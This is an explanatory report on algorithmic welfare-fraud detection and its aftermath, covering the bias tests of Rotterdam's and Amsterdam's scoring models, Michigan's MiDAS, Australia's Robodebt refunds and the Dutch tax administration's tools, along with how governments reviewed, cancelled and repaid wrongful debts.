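One of the five SyRI projects covered Bloemhof and Hillesluis, two Rotterdam neighbourhoods, and the city council debated the project in July 2019. By then, Rotterdam was also scoring its own welfare recipients. Since 2017 it had used a machine-learning model, which it built with the consulting firm Accenture, to rank roughly 30,000 people by their apparent risk of fraud.

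The model used 315 pieces of information about each person. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* lists age, gender, language skills, neighbourhood and marital status among them, as well as caseworkers' subjective assessments, including comments on people's appearance. The city trained the model on people it had already investigated, each labelled "fraud" or "no fraud". The fraud label covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating, so the model learned to flag both.

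The software consisted of 500 decision trees. Each tree used up to nine questions about a person, such as whether they were a woman, and produced a value from the answers. Later trees were built to correct the errors of earlier ones, and the software combined all the values into a score between 0 and 1. Officials referred people in the top 10 per cent for investigation. That would be 3,000 of the 30,000 people, but Lighthouse Reports puts the average at about 1,000 a year, so the city probably investigated only the highest scorers in that group. An investigation could mean a request for bank statements or a home visit in which inspectors reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

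The model was not very good at finding fraud. The city's evaluation found it 50 per cent more accurate than choosing people at random. If random checks found violations in 20 of every 100 people, for example, checks on people the model chose would find violations in 30. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed a graph of the model's performance for the journalists, described it as "essentially random guessing". Her description is harsher than the city's figure suggests, but even by that figure the gain was small for a system that used so much personal information.

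In April 2021, the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, published *Gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"). The auditors identified fluency in Dutch as an input that could lead to discrimination. Even if a model does not use ethnicity, a related characteristic such as low literacy can act as a proxy for it, according to parliamentary questions in the lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2021). The auditors also found that residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, according to Lighthouse Reports and WIRED.

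Within days, FNV and Platform Burgerrechten (2021) asked the city council to stop profiling people until it was clear whether and how it could do so lawfully. They wanted the city to help people on benefits with their paperwork instead. The city accepted all the auditors' recommendations and put the model on hold in mid-2021. In a plan published that July, Gemeente Rotterdam (2021) proposed hiring an algorithm expert, setting up an advisory board and standardising impact assessments. The audit office later reviewed the city's algorithms again, and its criticism was considerably milder, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI*.

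The audit is the most likely cause of the suspension, perhaps together with other internal work that the city has not described in detail. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had stopped because its own assessments found bias that it could not remove. However, it also confirmed that it had never used a script in its code for checking whether the model selected some groups too often. Lighthouse Reports' 2023 investigation cannot have forced the suspension, as the model had already been on hold for well over a year, although MIT Technology Review later credited the investigation with doing so.

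### Reconstructing the Rotterdam model

The 2023 investigation provided much better evidence of how the model treated people. Rotterdam gave the journalists the code and the finished model, but withheld the training data to protect privacy. It also sent them charts summarising that data, without realising that the file behind the charts contained real people's records, with names and other identifying details removed. This let the journalists run the model on its training data.

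First they compared the groups as they were. A model satisfies "statistical parity" for gender if women and men are equally likely to land in the high-risk group:

P(high risk | woman) = P(high risk | man)

Women might have scored higher because those in the data were younger or poorer than the men, rather than because of their gender. To isolate the effect of gender, the journalists made two copies of the data, set everyone's gender to male in one and female in the other, and scored each person in both. Nothing else changed, so any difference between a person's two scores came from the gender entry. They repeated both tests for all 315 inputs, on the real data and on an artificial version, and tried several cut-offs for "high risk".

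The model gave higher scores to women, parents, young people, people who lived with roommates, people short of money and people with addiction problems. Speaking Dutch poorly also raised the score. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has found that selecting people by language is indirect discrimination by origin. Lighthouse Reports and WIRED concluded that the system discriminated by ethnicity and gender.

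The tests are strong evidence of what the model responded to, but weaker evidence of how often it wrongly sent people for investigation. The journalists did not have the outcomes for each group, so they could not compare women's scores with how many women had broken the rules. The training data also came from people the city had chosen to investigate, who were not typical of everyone on welfare.

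It is unclear how Rotterdam has selected people since 2021, and there appears to be no published bias test of whatever replaced the model.

### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Amsterdam had once used the Fraud Scorecard, a much simpler system that scored people on crude factors such as education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender. The scorecard was phased out nationally in 2020, but Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* revealed that several municipalities went on using DPS-Matrix, software that contained the same scoring method.

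In 2019, Amsterdam began designing a replacement called Smart Check, meant to avoid such problems. When someone applies for welfare there, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the file to investigators. Smart Check would take over this first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which reproduces a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*.

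The designers of Amsterdam's Smart Check used 15 inputs, compared with Rotterdam's 315, including a person's assets, previous benefit applications and number of registered addresses. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They also chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that people can inspect more easily. The city was far more open about Smart Check than the state had been about SyRI, listing it on a public register and giving journalists several versions of it.

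The city consulted its data protection officer, an outside privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, all of whom approved. The designers dropped some inputs, including age, after feedback from the Participation Council, which represents people on benefits, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment. It argued that running everyone through an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

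The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations, so the model could learn any prejudices that had influenced them. More than half of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The city admitted that the labels depended on subjective judgement.

### Testing Smart Check for bias

To test the model, the city had to decide what counted as fair. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports the original version's results on four common fairness measures.

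| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse under the model on three of the measures. But flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong, so someone who looked only at the flagged files could have concluded that the model was biased against Dutch people.

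The city chose to equalise the second measure, the share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The share of a group that is wrongly flagged equals the share flagged multiplied by the share of those flags that are wrong. If the model wrongly flags 15 per cent of each group, but flags 50 per cent of one group and 35 per cent of the other in total, then 30 per cent of flags are wrong in the first group and about 43 per cent in the second. The share of applicants wrongly flagged and the share of flags that are wrong can both be equal across the groups only if the model also flags the groups equally often.

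The first test on newer cases used applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men.

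The team then reweighted the training data, changing how much each past case counted. It gave more weight to cases of people with Western nationalities that had deserved investigation and cases of people with non-Western nationalities that had not, and less weight to the rest. Afterwards, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same share of wrongful flags, and in an internal test the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

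The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents, and the reweighting meant to correct its bias widened that gap. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned in a letter that a model could appear fair to migrants in general and still treat migrant women unfairly. Checking every such combination of traits quickly becomes impractical because there are so many, with few people in each.

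### The pilot, and the return to caseworkers

From June to August 2023, Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model, and a flag could now lead to an investigation. The model flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding cases that deserved it. Its bias had also reversed, and it now wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

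The pilot produced too many investigations because most of the training cases had deserved investigation, so the model predicted far more problems than real applications contained, and because the city had set the score for a flag too low. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Chance may have played a part, since the pilot was small and the published results give no margin of error for the gaps between groups. To protect applicants' privacy, the city ran the journalists' tests on its own computers, and it could not reproduce all of its earlier results exactly. The journalists found no sign that it had altered any figures, and their results largely agreed with the city's internal reports.

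Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but he conceded that the city could not be certain the model did not discriminate. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the council he had decided to stop the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to defend a pilot that showed enormous bias. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The projected savings would have covered this in about three months. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, has since ruled out using AI to assess welfare applicants.

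Caseworkers again decide which applications to send to investigators. In this case, the city had measured its caseworkers' mistakes while developing Smart Check and found that they, too, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, thinks going back to caseworkers avoided the issue. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold software to a higher standard than officials, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. A model can at least be tested repeatedly on the same cases.

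Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated, as her group had always said, but she did not see that as a reason to add an algorithm. Advocates for people on benefits also worried that software would make mistakes harder to correct because officials could hide behind it. De Zwart objected to any use of other people's past behaviour to judge an applicant, a problem that reweighting would not fix. He suggested that the city instead build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

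In the pilot, caseworkers did better than this particular model, but that doesn't show they would do better than every model. Both wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, but the model sent more people to investigators with about the same success rate, so it would have led to more people being investigated needlessly. Stopping the model prevented those extra investigations but did not change the caseworkers' own bias. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.

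## Withdrawing decision authority while keeping the software and data

Amsterdam could drop Smart Check entirely because it did only one job. MiDAS made fraud findings, but it also collected unemployment tax from Michigan's employers and paid out benefits, according to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017), and the mainframe it had replaced was 30 years old. Michigan therefore withdrew the software's authority to make fraud findings in 2015 but kept using the software for another eleven years.

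An automated welfare system has six main parts. Data feeds bring in records from employers, the tax office or other agencies. Matching rules compare those records with what a person has reported. Flags mark the cases that look wrong and may hold up payment. The other three parts are the decision, the notice that tells the person about it, and the collection of any debt. A government can switch off or change one part and leave the others running, as Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands all did.

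| Part | Michigan, after August 2015 | Australia, after November 2019 | Netherlands, after 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data feeds | Kept, with wage records tied to particular weeks | Kept, with payroll data added | Kept for payments; FSV blacklist closed |
| Matching rules | Kept | Changed: averaging can point to a case but not prove a debt | Kept: yearly settlement against actual income |
| Flags | Kept | Kept in a new form | Risk classification model switched off |
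| Decision | Changed: staff review every potential fraud case | Changed: officers need other evidence of income | Kept by officials, under a proportionate rule |
| Notice | Changed: post as well as email | Changed: recipients see payroll figures when they report | Kept |
| Collection | Kept, but delayed during appeals | Stopped for averaged debts | Kept, but suspended for affected parents |

### MiDAS after auto-adjudication

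Besides having staff review every case, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency promised to send its fraud findings by mail as well as email, write clearer forms and delay collection while an appeal was pending. In July 2017 it set up an Investigations Division.

The early results were mixed. A state audit in April 2016 found that the agency still needed to give people a better explanation of why it was accusing them of fraud, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). In the year to September 2016, almost all of it after the halt, judges reversed or modified the agency's decision in 41 per cent of appeals. That figure covers all kinds of disputes, and the agency pointed out that hearings often reveal facts it had not seen.

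MiDAS kept doing most of what it had done before. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency described how the system worked in *Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023), a response to state auditors. When the agency received conflicting information about an ordinary state claim, MiDAS could stop payment, open an issue that established an overpayment and any fraud penalty, and send the claimant a questionnaire. Much the same steps led to automatic accusations in 2013, but staff are now supposed to make the finding.

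Fraud penalties fell to almost nothing and then rose again. In 2018, the agency opened 4,506 investigations and imposed US$36,756 in penalties. In 2023, before the year ended, it had opened 30,938 investigations and imposed nearly US$12.5 million in penalties. The agency attributed the increase to more cross-checks against government databases and better replies from employers. An outsider cannot determine from these totals alone how many of the penalties were correct.

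A fraud flag that stops payment can have much the same effect as a decision to deny the claim. In June 2020, 90,000 unpaid claims had been flagged for potential fraud, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA to eliminate claims backlog* (2020). By December 2022, the agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had made no payments in nearly 80 per cent of them, according to a state audit reported by Michigan Capitol Confidential, a think tank's news site. Many of those claims came from impostors, but genuine claimants in the same queue also went unpaid, possibly with no finding to appeal against.

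### The pandemic

In 2020 the agency made the opposite error, paying very large sums to people who were not entitled to them. About 3.5 million people filed for benefits during the pandemic. On 28 March 2020 the agency moved its whole Investigations Division to other work. From 5 April to 19 May, while the investigators were still reassigned, a programming change also allowed people to file a claim and receive a first payment on the same day, before a separate screening program called Fraud Manager had processed the claim.

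Accounts disagree about whether the lapse in fraud controls was intentional. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency blames a developer's sequencing error. According to Bridge Michigan, state auditors reported in January 2023 that the agency had removed fraud controls under its previous director to process claims faster. Both explanations could be true. In December 2021 the governor ordered the agency never to suspend Fraud Manager without approval from the head of its parent department, which suggests that suspending it had been too easy.

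The consulting firm Deloitte estimated that US$2.8 billion went to likely impostors. The auditors' figure of US$10.2 billion, about a quarter of all benefits paid, covers everyone who was ineligible or might have been. Much of the larger sum probably had nothing to do with fraud screening. An earlier audit found that the agency had used unauthorised eligibility guidelines and had paid more than 347,000 people whom it later deemed ineligible, according to WKAR's *Auditor General’s report finds UIA overpaid nearly $4 billion in unemployment claims* (2021). In July 2021 the agency told about 700,000 people that it had to revalidate their claims. Officials had set those guidelines, and the software applied them on the same scale as it had once applied the fraud rules.

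The pandemic also showed that MiDAS was hard to change. In June 2022 the agency requested programming to impose fraud penalties on certain federal pandemic claims, and it still had not received it 18 months later. When a court in a separate case ordered the agency to halt collection, which was only one part of the system, the software changes affected more than 1.8 million claimants and occupied agency staff, state technologists and the vendor's developers for most of a year.

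### Replacing MiDAS

Michigan chose Deloitte to build a replacement for MiDAS in November 2022. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment agency chooses Deloitte to replace aging computer system* (2022) gave the price as more than US$78 million over ten years, compared with US$47 million for MiDAS, and 2025 as the date for full operation. Deloitte had helped the agency with finances and fraud investigations since July 2020. According to Government Technology, the five bidders included FAST Enterprises, the existing MiDAS vendor.

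The two sides signed the contract in April 2023. The agency's new system, MiUI, was to open to employers on 15 December 2025 and to claimants in summer 2026, according to SBAM's *Michigan’s Unemployment Insurance Agency Delays the Rollout of MiUI System* (2025). Technical problems led the agency to move the employer launch to 23 February 2026, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan Employer Advisor January 2026* (2026). Detroit Regional Chamber's *Michigan Sets Nov. 9 Launch for New Unemployment System* (2026) reports that the agency then set the benefits launch for 9 November 2026, after which it would retire MiWAM, the web accounts through which the public used the old system.

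According to CBS News' *What Michigan residents can expect from state's new unemployment benefit system*, the benefits half has since launched, and the agency took the old system offline for a week beforehand to transfer records. The agency's director, Jason Palmer, said people who couldn't file that week would not be penalized but might receive a notice that they were late, which staff would resolve.

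Replacing the platform does not determine who makes fraud findings. Michigan bought a system with its own fraud-detection program, and the agency promoted the system partly as a way to improve fraud prevention. Auditors had warned in 2023 that the same deficiencies would continue in any system without adequate internal controls, and called for "improved human intervention".

### Australia's data matching after Robodebt

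The Australian government stopped treating averaged income as enough to prove a debt, but kept comparing benefit records with tax records. An internal email quoted in HR Career's *Robodebt reined in* said the scheme would "require additional proof" when averaging pointed to an overpayment. Averaging could therefore still lead an officer to a case. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Services Australia's Income Compliance Report* records that in May 2020 the government promised refunds even where a debt rested only partly on averaging.

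The department became Services Australia in 2020. Its staff instructions, released as *LEX 76259*, state that it is unlawful to raise or calculate an employment-income debt solely from averaged tax data. The Department of Social Services' *6.3.9 Confirming employment income* lists evidence that officers can ask for, including payslips, employer reports, bank statements and the certificates employers issue when someone leaves a job. Recipients may still have to find these documents themselves, so some of the burden that Robodebt put on them remains. But if nobody can find the documents, the agency can no longer raise a debt from averaged income alone.

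Using payslips can bring back a smaller version of the same error, because an employer's pay period often overlaps two benefit fortnights. Suppose a payslip shows A$1,400 for 14 days, of which ten fall in one benefit fortnight and four in the next. Splitting the money by days gives A$1,000 and A$400, even if the person worked every shift in the last four days. Under the instructions, staff should use daily earnings if the payslips support that method. Otherwise they should consider whether a pay period falls entirely within one benefit fortnight, and should not divide income across an overlap. For older debts, staff must also check whether anyone used averaging and, if so, refer the case to a specialist helpdesk, according to a passage of the staff manual quoted on Right to Know, a freedom-of-information request site.

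Payroll reporting has since given Services Australia much better data. Through Single Touch Payroll, employers tell the tax office what they have paid each time they run their payroll, and a 2020 law let the agency use these records. iTnews' *Services Australia prepares to match payroll data to prevent overpayments* pointed out that the agency announced the new matching only months after agreeing to repay more than A$700 million to people targeted by Robodebt. Recipients now also report income when their employer pays it instead of when they earn it, so payroll records and benefit reports cover the same payments.

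The payroll figures appear in a recipient's report before Services Australia applies them. The agency requires recipients to review the figures and correct them if necessary, and nobody can opt out. If someone reporting online rejects an employer's details, those details appear again at the next report. If the person rejects them again, the matter goes to a trained officer.

For the worker in the earlier example, who lost a job halfway through the year, payroll data would show 13 payments and then none, so there would be nothing to average. A mistake should also come to light within weeks, while the person still has the payslip. Confirmation is the weak point, because people who need their benefit may accept a wrong figure to avoid delay, much as Mr S, the security guard, accepted his annual total.

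In December 2024 the government also announced new uses for the data feed. It would share payroll data with the jobseeker programme Workforce Australia to improve oversight of jobseekers' obligations and check providers' claims for payment. Chen (2024), in *ATO shares payroll data to monitor mutual obligations, provider claims*, described compliance action as "off the table for now".

### What the Dutch tax administration kept

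The Dutch authorities switched off more of their selection tools but needed to change less of their payment systems. The tax administration closed the FSV blacklist in February 2020 and stopped using the risk classification model later that year. Officials kept their authority to decide but now had to apply the proportionate rule. The payment systems kept running because hundreds of thousands of families depended on them.

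The tax administration kept the FSV's records after closing the blacklist, which allowed it to later write to the people listed and tell them so. Switching off a model in one office may also leave it in place elsewhere, as the childcare model's link to the joint anti-fraud projects suggests.

### Should a government keep the platform?

The strongest reason to keep a platform is that people depend on it for their payments. Between mid-March and late June 2020, Michigan's agency paid US$14.3 billion to more than two million workers through MiDAS, the same system that had falsely accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. A government that shuts down such a system before a replacement is ready may harm more people in a month than the faulty function harmed in a year.

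Governments also need old records to remedy past errors. Michigan's staff needed them to re-examine past fraud findings. In the *Bauserman* class action, a mediator used detailed records to work out how many people auto-adjudication had affected, how much the state had seized and how much it had already returned, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action*. A government could archive the records and shut down the live system, but it would still need software to read the archive.

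An agency that switches off automated decisions can also switch them back on. There is no sign that Michigan has restored auto-adjudication, but the events of 2020 showed how quickly a programming change could remove a safeguard. After an audit in May 2022, nearly seven years after the halt, the agency promised a procedure for documenting who had approved each change to the system, according to WXYZ's *Audit finds Michigan unemployment agency did not always protect private tax information*. Until such controls work, a ban on automated findings depends heavily on managers remembering the reason for it.

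An agency that keeps the software usually has to keep relying on the company that supplies it. The Michigan agency itself blamed "vendor dependence" for how slowly it made changes. Its ten-year contract with Deloitte may solve the immediate problem, since the new software is supposed to be easier to change, but it could leave the agency just as dependent on a different company.

On balance, Michigan was right to keep MiDAS running in 2015. It is harder to justify waiting until 2022 to choose a replacement, or leaving the system so difficult to modify in the meantime.

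### Testing whether a reviewer has real authority

If an agency keeps the platform, a lot depends on the staff who now review its flags before a decision. The agency can say that staff review every case even if they only click "approve". To tell whether they are actually reviewing cases, it helps to measure how long they spend on each one, what evidence they can get, and how often they reject a flag.

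Staff time limits how carefully an agency can review cases. Services Australia staff took an average of roughly one and a half to four and a half hours, depending on the type of case, to investigate and recalculate each debt in a sample of old debts, according to Right to Know's *LEX 78943*. Michigan recorded 2.1 million fraud investigations between January 2020 and December 2022 and closed 72.7 per cent of them, or about 1.5 million. If the agency had 100 investigators each working 1,700 hours a year, they would have had 510,000 hours over those three years, or about 20 minutes per closed case, with no time for anything else. MiDAS rules closed some of the cases, which is probably the only way the agency could have handled so many. Twenty minutes may be plenty for an obvious stolen identity, but it is very little for deciding whether someone lied about their wages.

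Reviewers also need evidence from outside the system that flagged the case. Because of a data-import fault, MiDAS often issued accusations based on incomplete information, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. A reviewer who relied only on MiDAS records would have had the same gap. Reviewers should be able to get weekly pay records from the employer and hear the claimant's explanation, which claimants can give only if the notice states what the agency suspects.

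Access to evidence is not enough if the reviewer has to apply a bad rule. According to Right to Know's *LEX45328*, Robodebt's online process passed cases to an officer when, for example, someone lacked payslips or disagreed with an estimate. But officers worked under the same policy, which let them fall back on averaging. Reviewers need the authority to close a case when they conclude that the agency has not proved it.

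The overturn rate is the share of flags that reviewers reject:

overturn rate = flags rejected ÷ flags reviewed

The share of flags that reviewers overturn means little without an estimate of how many flags are wrong. Suppose 400 of 1,000 flags are wrong and reviewers reject 50. Even if all 50 rejections are correct, the agency still wrongly accuses 350 people. If only 50 flags were wrong, the same overturn rate of 5 per cent could reflect excellent work. A high closure rate doesn't help either. Michigan closed 99.9 per cent of some 300,000 fraud referrals after manual review, but that shows only that staff finished the cases.

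The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) offers a rare comparison between 2013–15 fraud findings that the computer made alone and those that went on to an investigator. It excludes findings that people had appealed.

| How the agency made the original finding | Cases | Fraud findings later reversed |
|---|---|---|
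| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The completed review gave a somewhat lower error rate for fully automated findings than the 93 per cent the state had acknowledged earlier. The agency reversed a much smaller share of the findings that reached an investigator, but that was still nearly 10,000 findings. Investigators may have helped less than this difference suggests, because the cases referred to them may have been stronger from the start. In most of the reversals, the person had been overpaid but had not meant to deceive anyone, and human reviewers are supposed to judge intent.

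An agency could test its reviewers more directly by giving a random sample of cases to a second officer who sees the evidence but not the flag or the first officer's conclusion. It could also include old cases whose findings a judge has overturned, without identifying them, and count how many of those findings the reviewers reject.

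## Cancelling decisions in bulk

Careful reviewers protect people whose cases come up after a halt, but they don't correct wrong decisions already on file. An agency can cancel those decisions in bulk if it can state the fault as a rule, such as "this debt rests on averaged income", and its records show which decisions officials or software made that way. It also needs a legal power to reopen decisions that nobody has appealed.

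Australia had the power to cancel Robodebt decisions in bulk, because the head of the department can set aside a benefit decision and substitute a new one without waiting for a request. In November 2019, the government also conceded that averaged tax data alone could not prove a debt. But the department had never marked which debts it had calculated by averaging, so staff had to look at all of the roughly 750,000 Robodebt debts before the department could cancel the averaged ones.

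### Finding the averaged debts

*Services Australia's Income Compliance Program*, a report by the then Commonwealth Ombudsman (Manthorpe, 2021), describes how Services Australia staff sorted each debt by hand from November 2019. They sorted the debts by whether they were based wholly on averaging, partly on averaging or entirely on other evidence, such as payslips. They put averaged debts in a separate group if the file had "clear evidence" that the person had agreed to the figures.

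The main sign of averaging was a run of identical earnings, which casual work rarely produces. Staff started with debts where at least 90 per cent of the period had consecutive identical earnings, then moved to those with some identical earnings, and finally to those with none. A fixed salary produces the same pattern, so staff also compared the earnings with the tax data and read the notes on file.

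In February 2020 the agency widened the search to include debts from the scheme's first, manual year and others that its system had failed to pick up. This added more than 97,000 averaged debts. Staff had assessed 96 per cent of debts by the end of February and had largely finished by May. In August the agency put the total at 525,648 averaged debts, about 70 per cent of all the debts the scheme had raised.

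The sorting depended heavily on judgement. Services Australia used staff who had worked on income reviews and could recognise averaging, but did not require them to record why they put a debt in a particular group. It rechecked 45,000 of their decisions. In June 2020 it estimated that it might still have missed between 2,000 and 6,000 averaged debts, and by October it had found 113 of them. The accounting firm KPMG thought the process reasonable given the state of the records, but reported that the agency had accepted a high risk of missing some debts.

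While it sorted the debts, Services Australia kept collecting each one until someone had identified it as averaged. The agency said it could not freeze all the Robodebt debts at once without freezing other debts too, because people who owed several debts made a single repayment, which the system divided among those debts. Manthorpe thought it should have been able to freeze them all, because temporarily pausing a valid debt does far less harm than collecting an unlawful one. He also criticised the agency for not writing to people about its review until the government announced refunds in May 2020. Some people could not get an advance on their benefit because they still had an averaged debt on their record.

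A marker on each file would have avoided most of this work and let the agency freeze or cancel the debts much sooner. Adding it when the department designed the system would have cost very little.

### Which debts Australia left out

The government's decision of 29 May 2020 covered debts from 1 July 2015 onwards that staff found were based wholly or partly on averaging, including debts that people had supposedly agreed to.

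Debts that the department had first averaged and later recalculated from payslips or bank statements did not qualify. About 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the class action had debts that ultimately did not rest on averaging, according to Murphy, the judge who approved the settlement. Their lawyers argued that these debts were still tainted because people had supplied the payslips in response to an unlawful demand. Murphy thought that argument would probably fail at trial because the income information was accurate.

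The result disadvantaged people who had cooperated. Suppose two people had each received A$1,000 too much. The first sent in payslips, and the department set the debt at the correct A$1,000. The second did not reply, and averaging produced a debt of A$1,500. If both paid, only the second person got a refund. Services Australia could still use proper evidence to raise a new debt against that person. In April 2021 it had not decided whether to do so, and Manthorpe criticised it for not warning people that it might.

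People who had appealed were also at a disadvantage at first. Before November 2019, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had upheld some averaged debts, at least in part. In August 2020 the agency told its staff that it could not change a tribunal decision, so those people would get nothing. It later sent such cases to a specialist team. By the agency's count, about 2,000 averaged debts, involving some 1,400 people, had gone to the tribunal since July 2015. Manthorpe saw no reason why someone who had appealed should do worse than someone who had not.

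He also recommended that the agency check debts from before July 2015 if people asked, and cancel any part that rested only on averaging. The department had used averaging as a last resort before Robodebt existed.

### Tracing people and paying them

Current benefit recipients were easy to repay because Services Australia already had their bank details. It wrote to them between 13 and 24 July 2020, telling them to expect the money within two to four weeks. Former recipients might have moved or changed banks, so from 27 July the agency asked them to confirm their details online. Those who did received their money within five business days. The agency sent reminders and text messages, telephoned people, used an outside company to check addresses and set no deadline for claiming. People who had not yet paid anything did not have to act, because the agency reduced their debt to zero.

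The refunds included interest and recovery fees. The payment system could transfer at most A$6,999 to a person in a day, so larger refunds arrived in instalments.

In September 2020 the agency found that 5,833 people were still paying towards averaged debts through their own bank or card arrangements, which only they could cancel. It gave 169 of them individual help. By November, 5,574 of the others had received their refund and another 36 had stopped paying. The agency was still trying to reach the remaining 54, who were former recipients.

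By the class-action settlement in November 2020, a year after the halt, the government had refunded A$707.9 million, about 94 per cent of what it had collected. It spent roughly six months of that year identifying the debts and less than five refunding most of the money.

About A$43 million in refunds remained unpaid at that point. At the average refund of about A$1,970, that would be owed to some 22,000 people, though the number could be quite different if former recipients had larger or smaller debts than average. There appears to be no published final count of the people who never received their money.

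The same agency has handled a later set of refunds much more slowly. It owes money to nearly 44,000 people who overpaid Centrelink, and began contacting them in late October 2025. When officials reported to a parliamentary hearing several months later, it had paid only 338 of them, according to SBS News' *Nearly 44,000 Australians are owed Centrelink refunds. Some died without knowing*. An investigation had also found that 111 people were owed nothing.

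### How much Australia cancelled and repaid

News reports give several totals for Robodebt, partly because they count different things and partly because the estimates changed.

| Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|
| A$1.763 billion | Debts the government unlawfully claimed from about 433,000 people |
| A$751 million | The part of those debts that it collected, from about 381,000 people |
| A$721 million | Its estimate in May 2020 of the refunds it would pay |
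| A$707.9 million | Refunds it had paid by the settlement in November 2020 |

*Government to repay $721 million generated via robodebt* (Ormsby, 2020) reported that the repayments announced in May 2020 covered 470,000 debts and 373,000 people. The minister called the A$721 million an estimate, according to iTnews' *Govt to pay back $721m wrongly raised through robodebt*, and staff continued to find debts based on income averaging afterwards. The 373,000 probably includes only people who were due money back, so it corresponds to the court's figure of 381,000, not its 433,000. The court's figures are better because they are later and come from evidence in the case.

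On the court's figures, the government promised to refund A$751 million of the A$1.763 billion and gave up its claim to the other A$1.012 billion, which people had never paid. The full amount is often mistaken for money the government took. *Australia agrees to record $528 million payout to victims* (2025), a Reuters story published by RNZ, says that the scheme recovered A$1.76 billion. Its total of A$2.4 billion for repayment and compensation also seems to include the full amount.

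That second sum is less certain. ZDNet's *Federal Court approves AU$112m compensation in settlement for robo-debt failure* reports that when the two sides first agreed to settle, the government spoke of dropping A$398 million in debts, well under half the amount the court's figures imply. The reports do not explain the difference.

### When a review costs more than it recovers

Cancelling every debt based on averaged income meant giving up some money that people owed. Whether a government should accept that loss depends partly on the cost of finding the valid debts.

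Suppose a share e of the debts is wrong, the average debt is d, and reviewing one costs c. If the agency cancels everything, it keeps no money and spends almost nothing. If it reviews everything, it keeps an average of (1 − e) × d per case and spends c. So a review recovers more than it costs only when

c < (1 − e) × d

For example, if 80 per cent of debts are wrong and the average debt is A$1,500, the limit is 0.2 × 1,500 = A$300 per review. This assumes that valid and wrong debts are about the same size and that the agency can collect every valid one. If it could collect only half of the valid debt, the limit would fall to A$150.

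An agency can also use the formula to divide a class of debts by size. If reviews cost A$200 each and 80 per cent of debts are wrong, only debts above 200 ÷ 0.2 = A$1,000 are worth reviewing, and the agency could cancel the smaller ones in bulk. Australia has since adopted a simpler version of this reasoning for ordinary debts. The social services minister said, in a statement published by finance minister Katy Gallagher, that Services Australia would stop chasing accidental debts that cost too much to recover.

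Reviewing the Robodebt debts might have paid for itself. The average debt was about A$3,350 (A$1.763 billion divided by 525,648 debts), so if 80 per cent were wrong, reviews would have broken even at about A$670 each. Staff later spent one and a half to four and a half hours on each old debt in a sample. At an assumed A$100 an hour, a review would have cost between A$150 and A$450, which is less than the break-even cost.

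Nobody knows how many of Robodebt's averaged debts were for the wrong amount, and a reviewer could confirm that an amount was correct only if the payslips or employer's records still existed. The debts' unlawfulness was a stronger reason to cancel them than the cost of reviewing them. The government had no lawful basis for an averaged debt even if the amount was right, so a reviewer would have had to build a new case against each person.

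The formula does not include delay. At the same pace, reviewing 525,648 debts would have taken between about 790,000 and 2.4 million hours. Five hundred reviewers, each working 1,700 hours a year, would have needed roughly one to three years, while people with wrong debts waited for their money. Reviewers would also have had to ask these people again for payslips, some nearly ten years old. Many had found this humiliating or frightening the first time.

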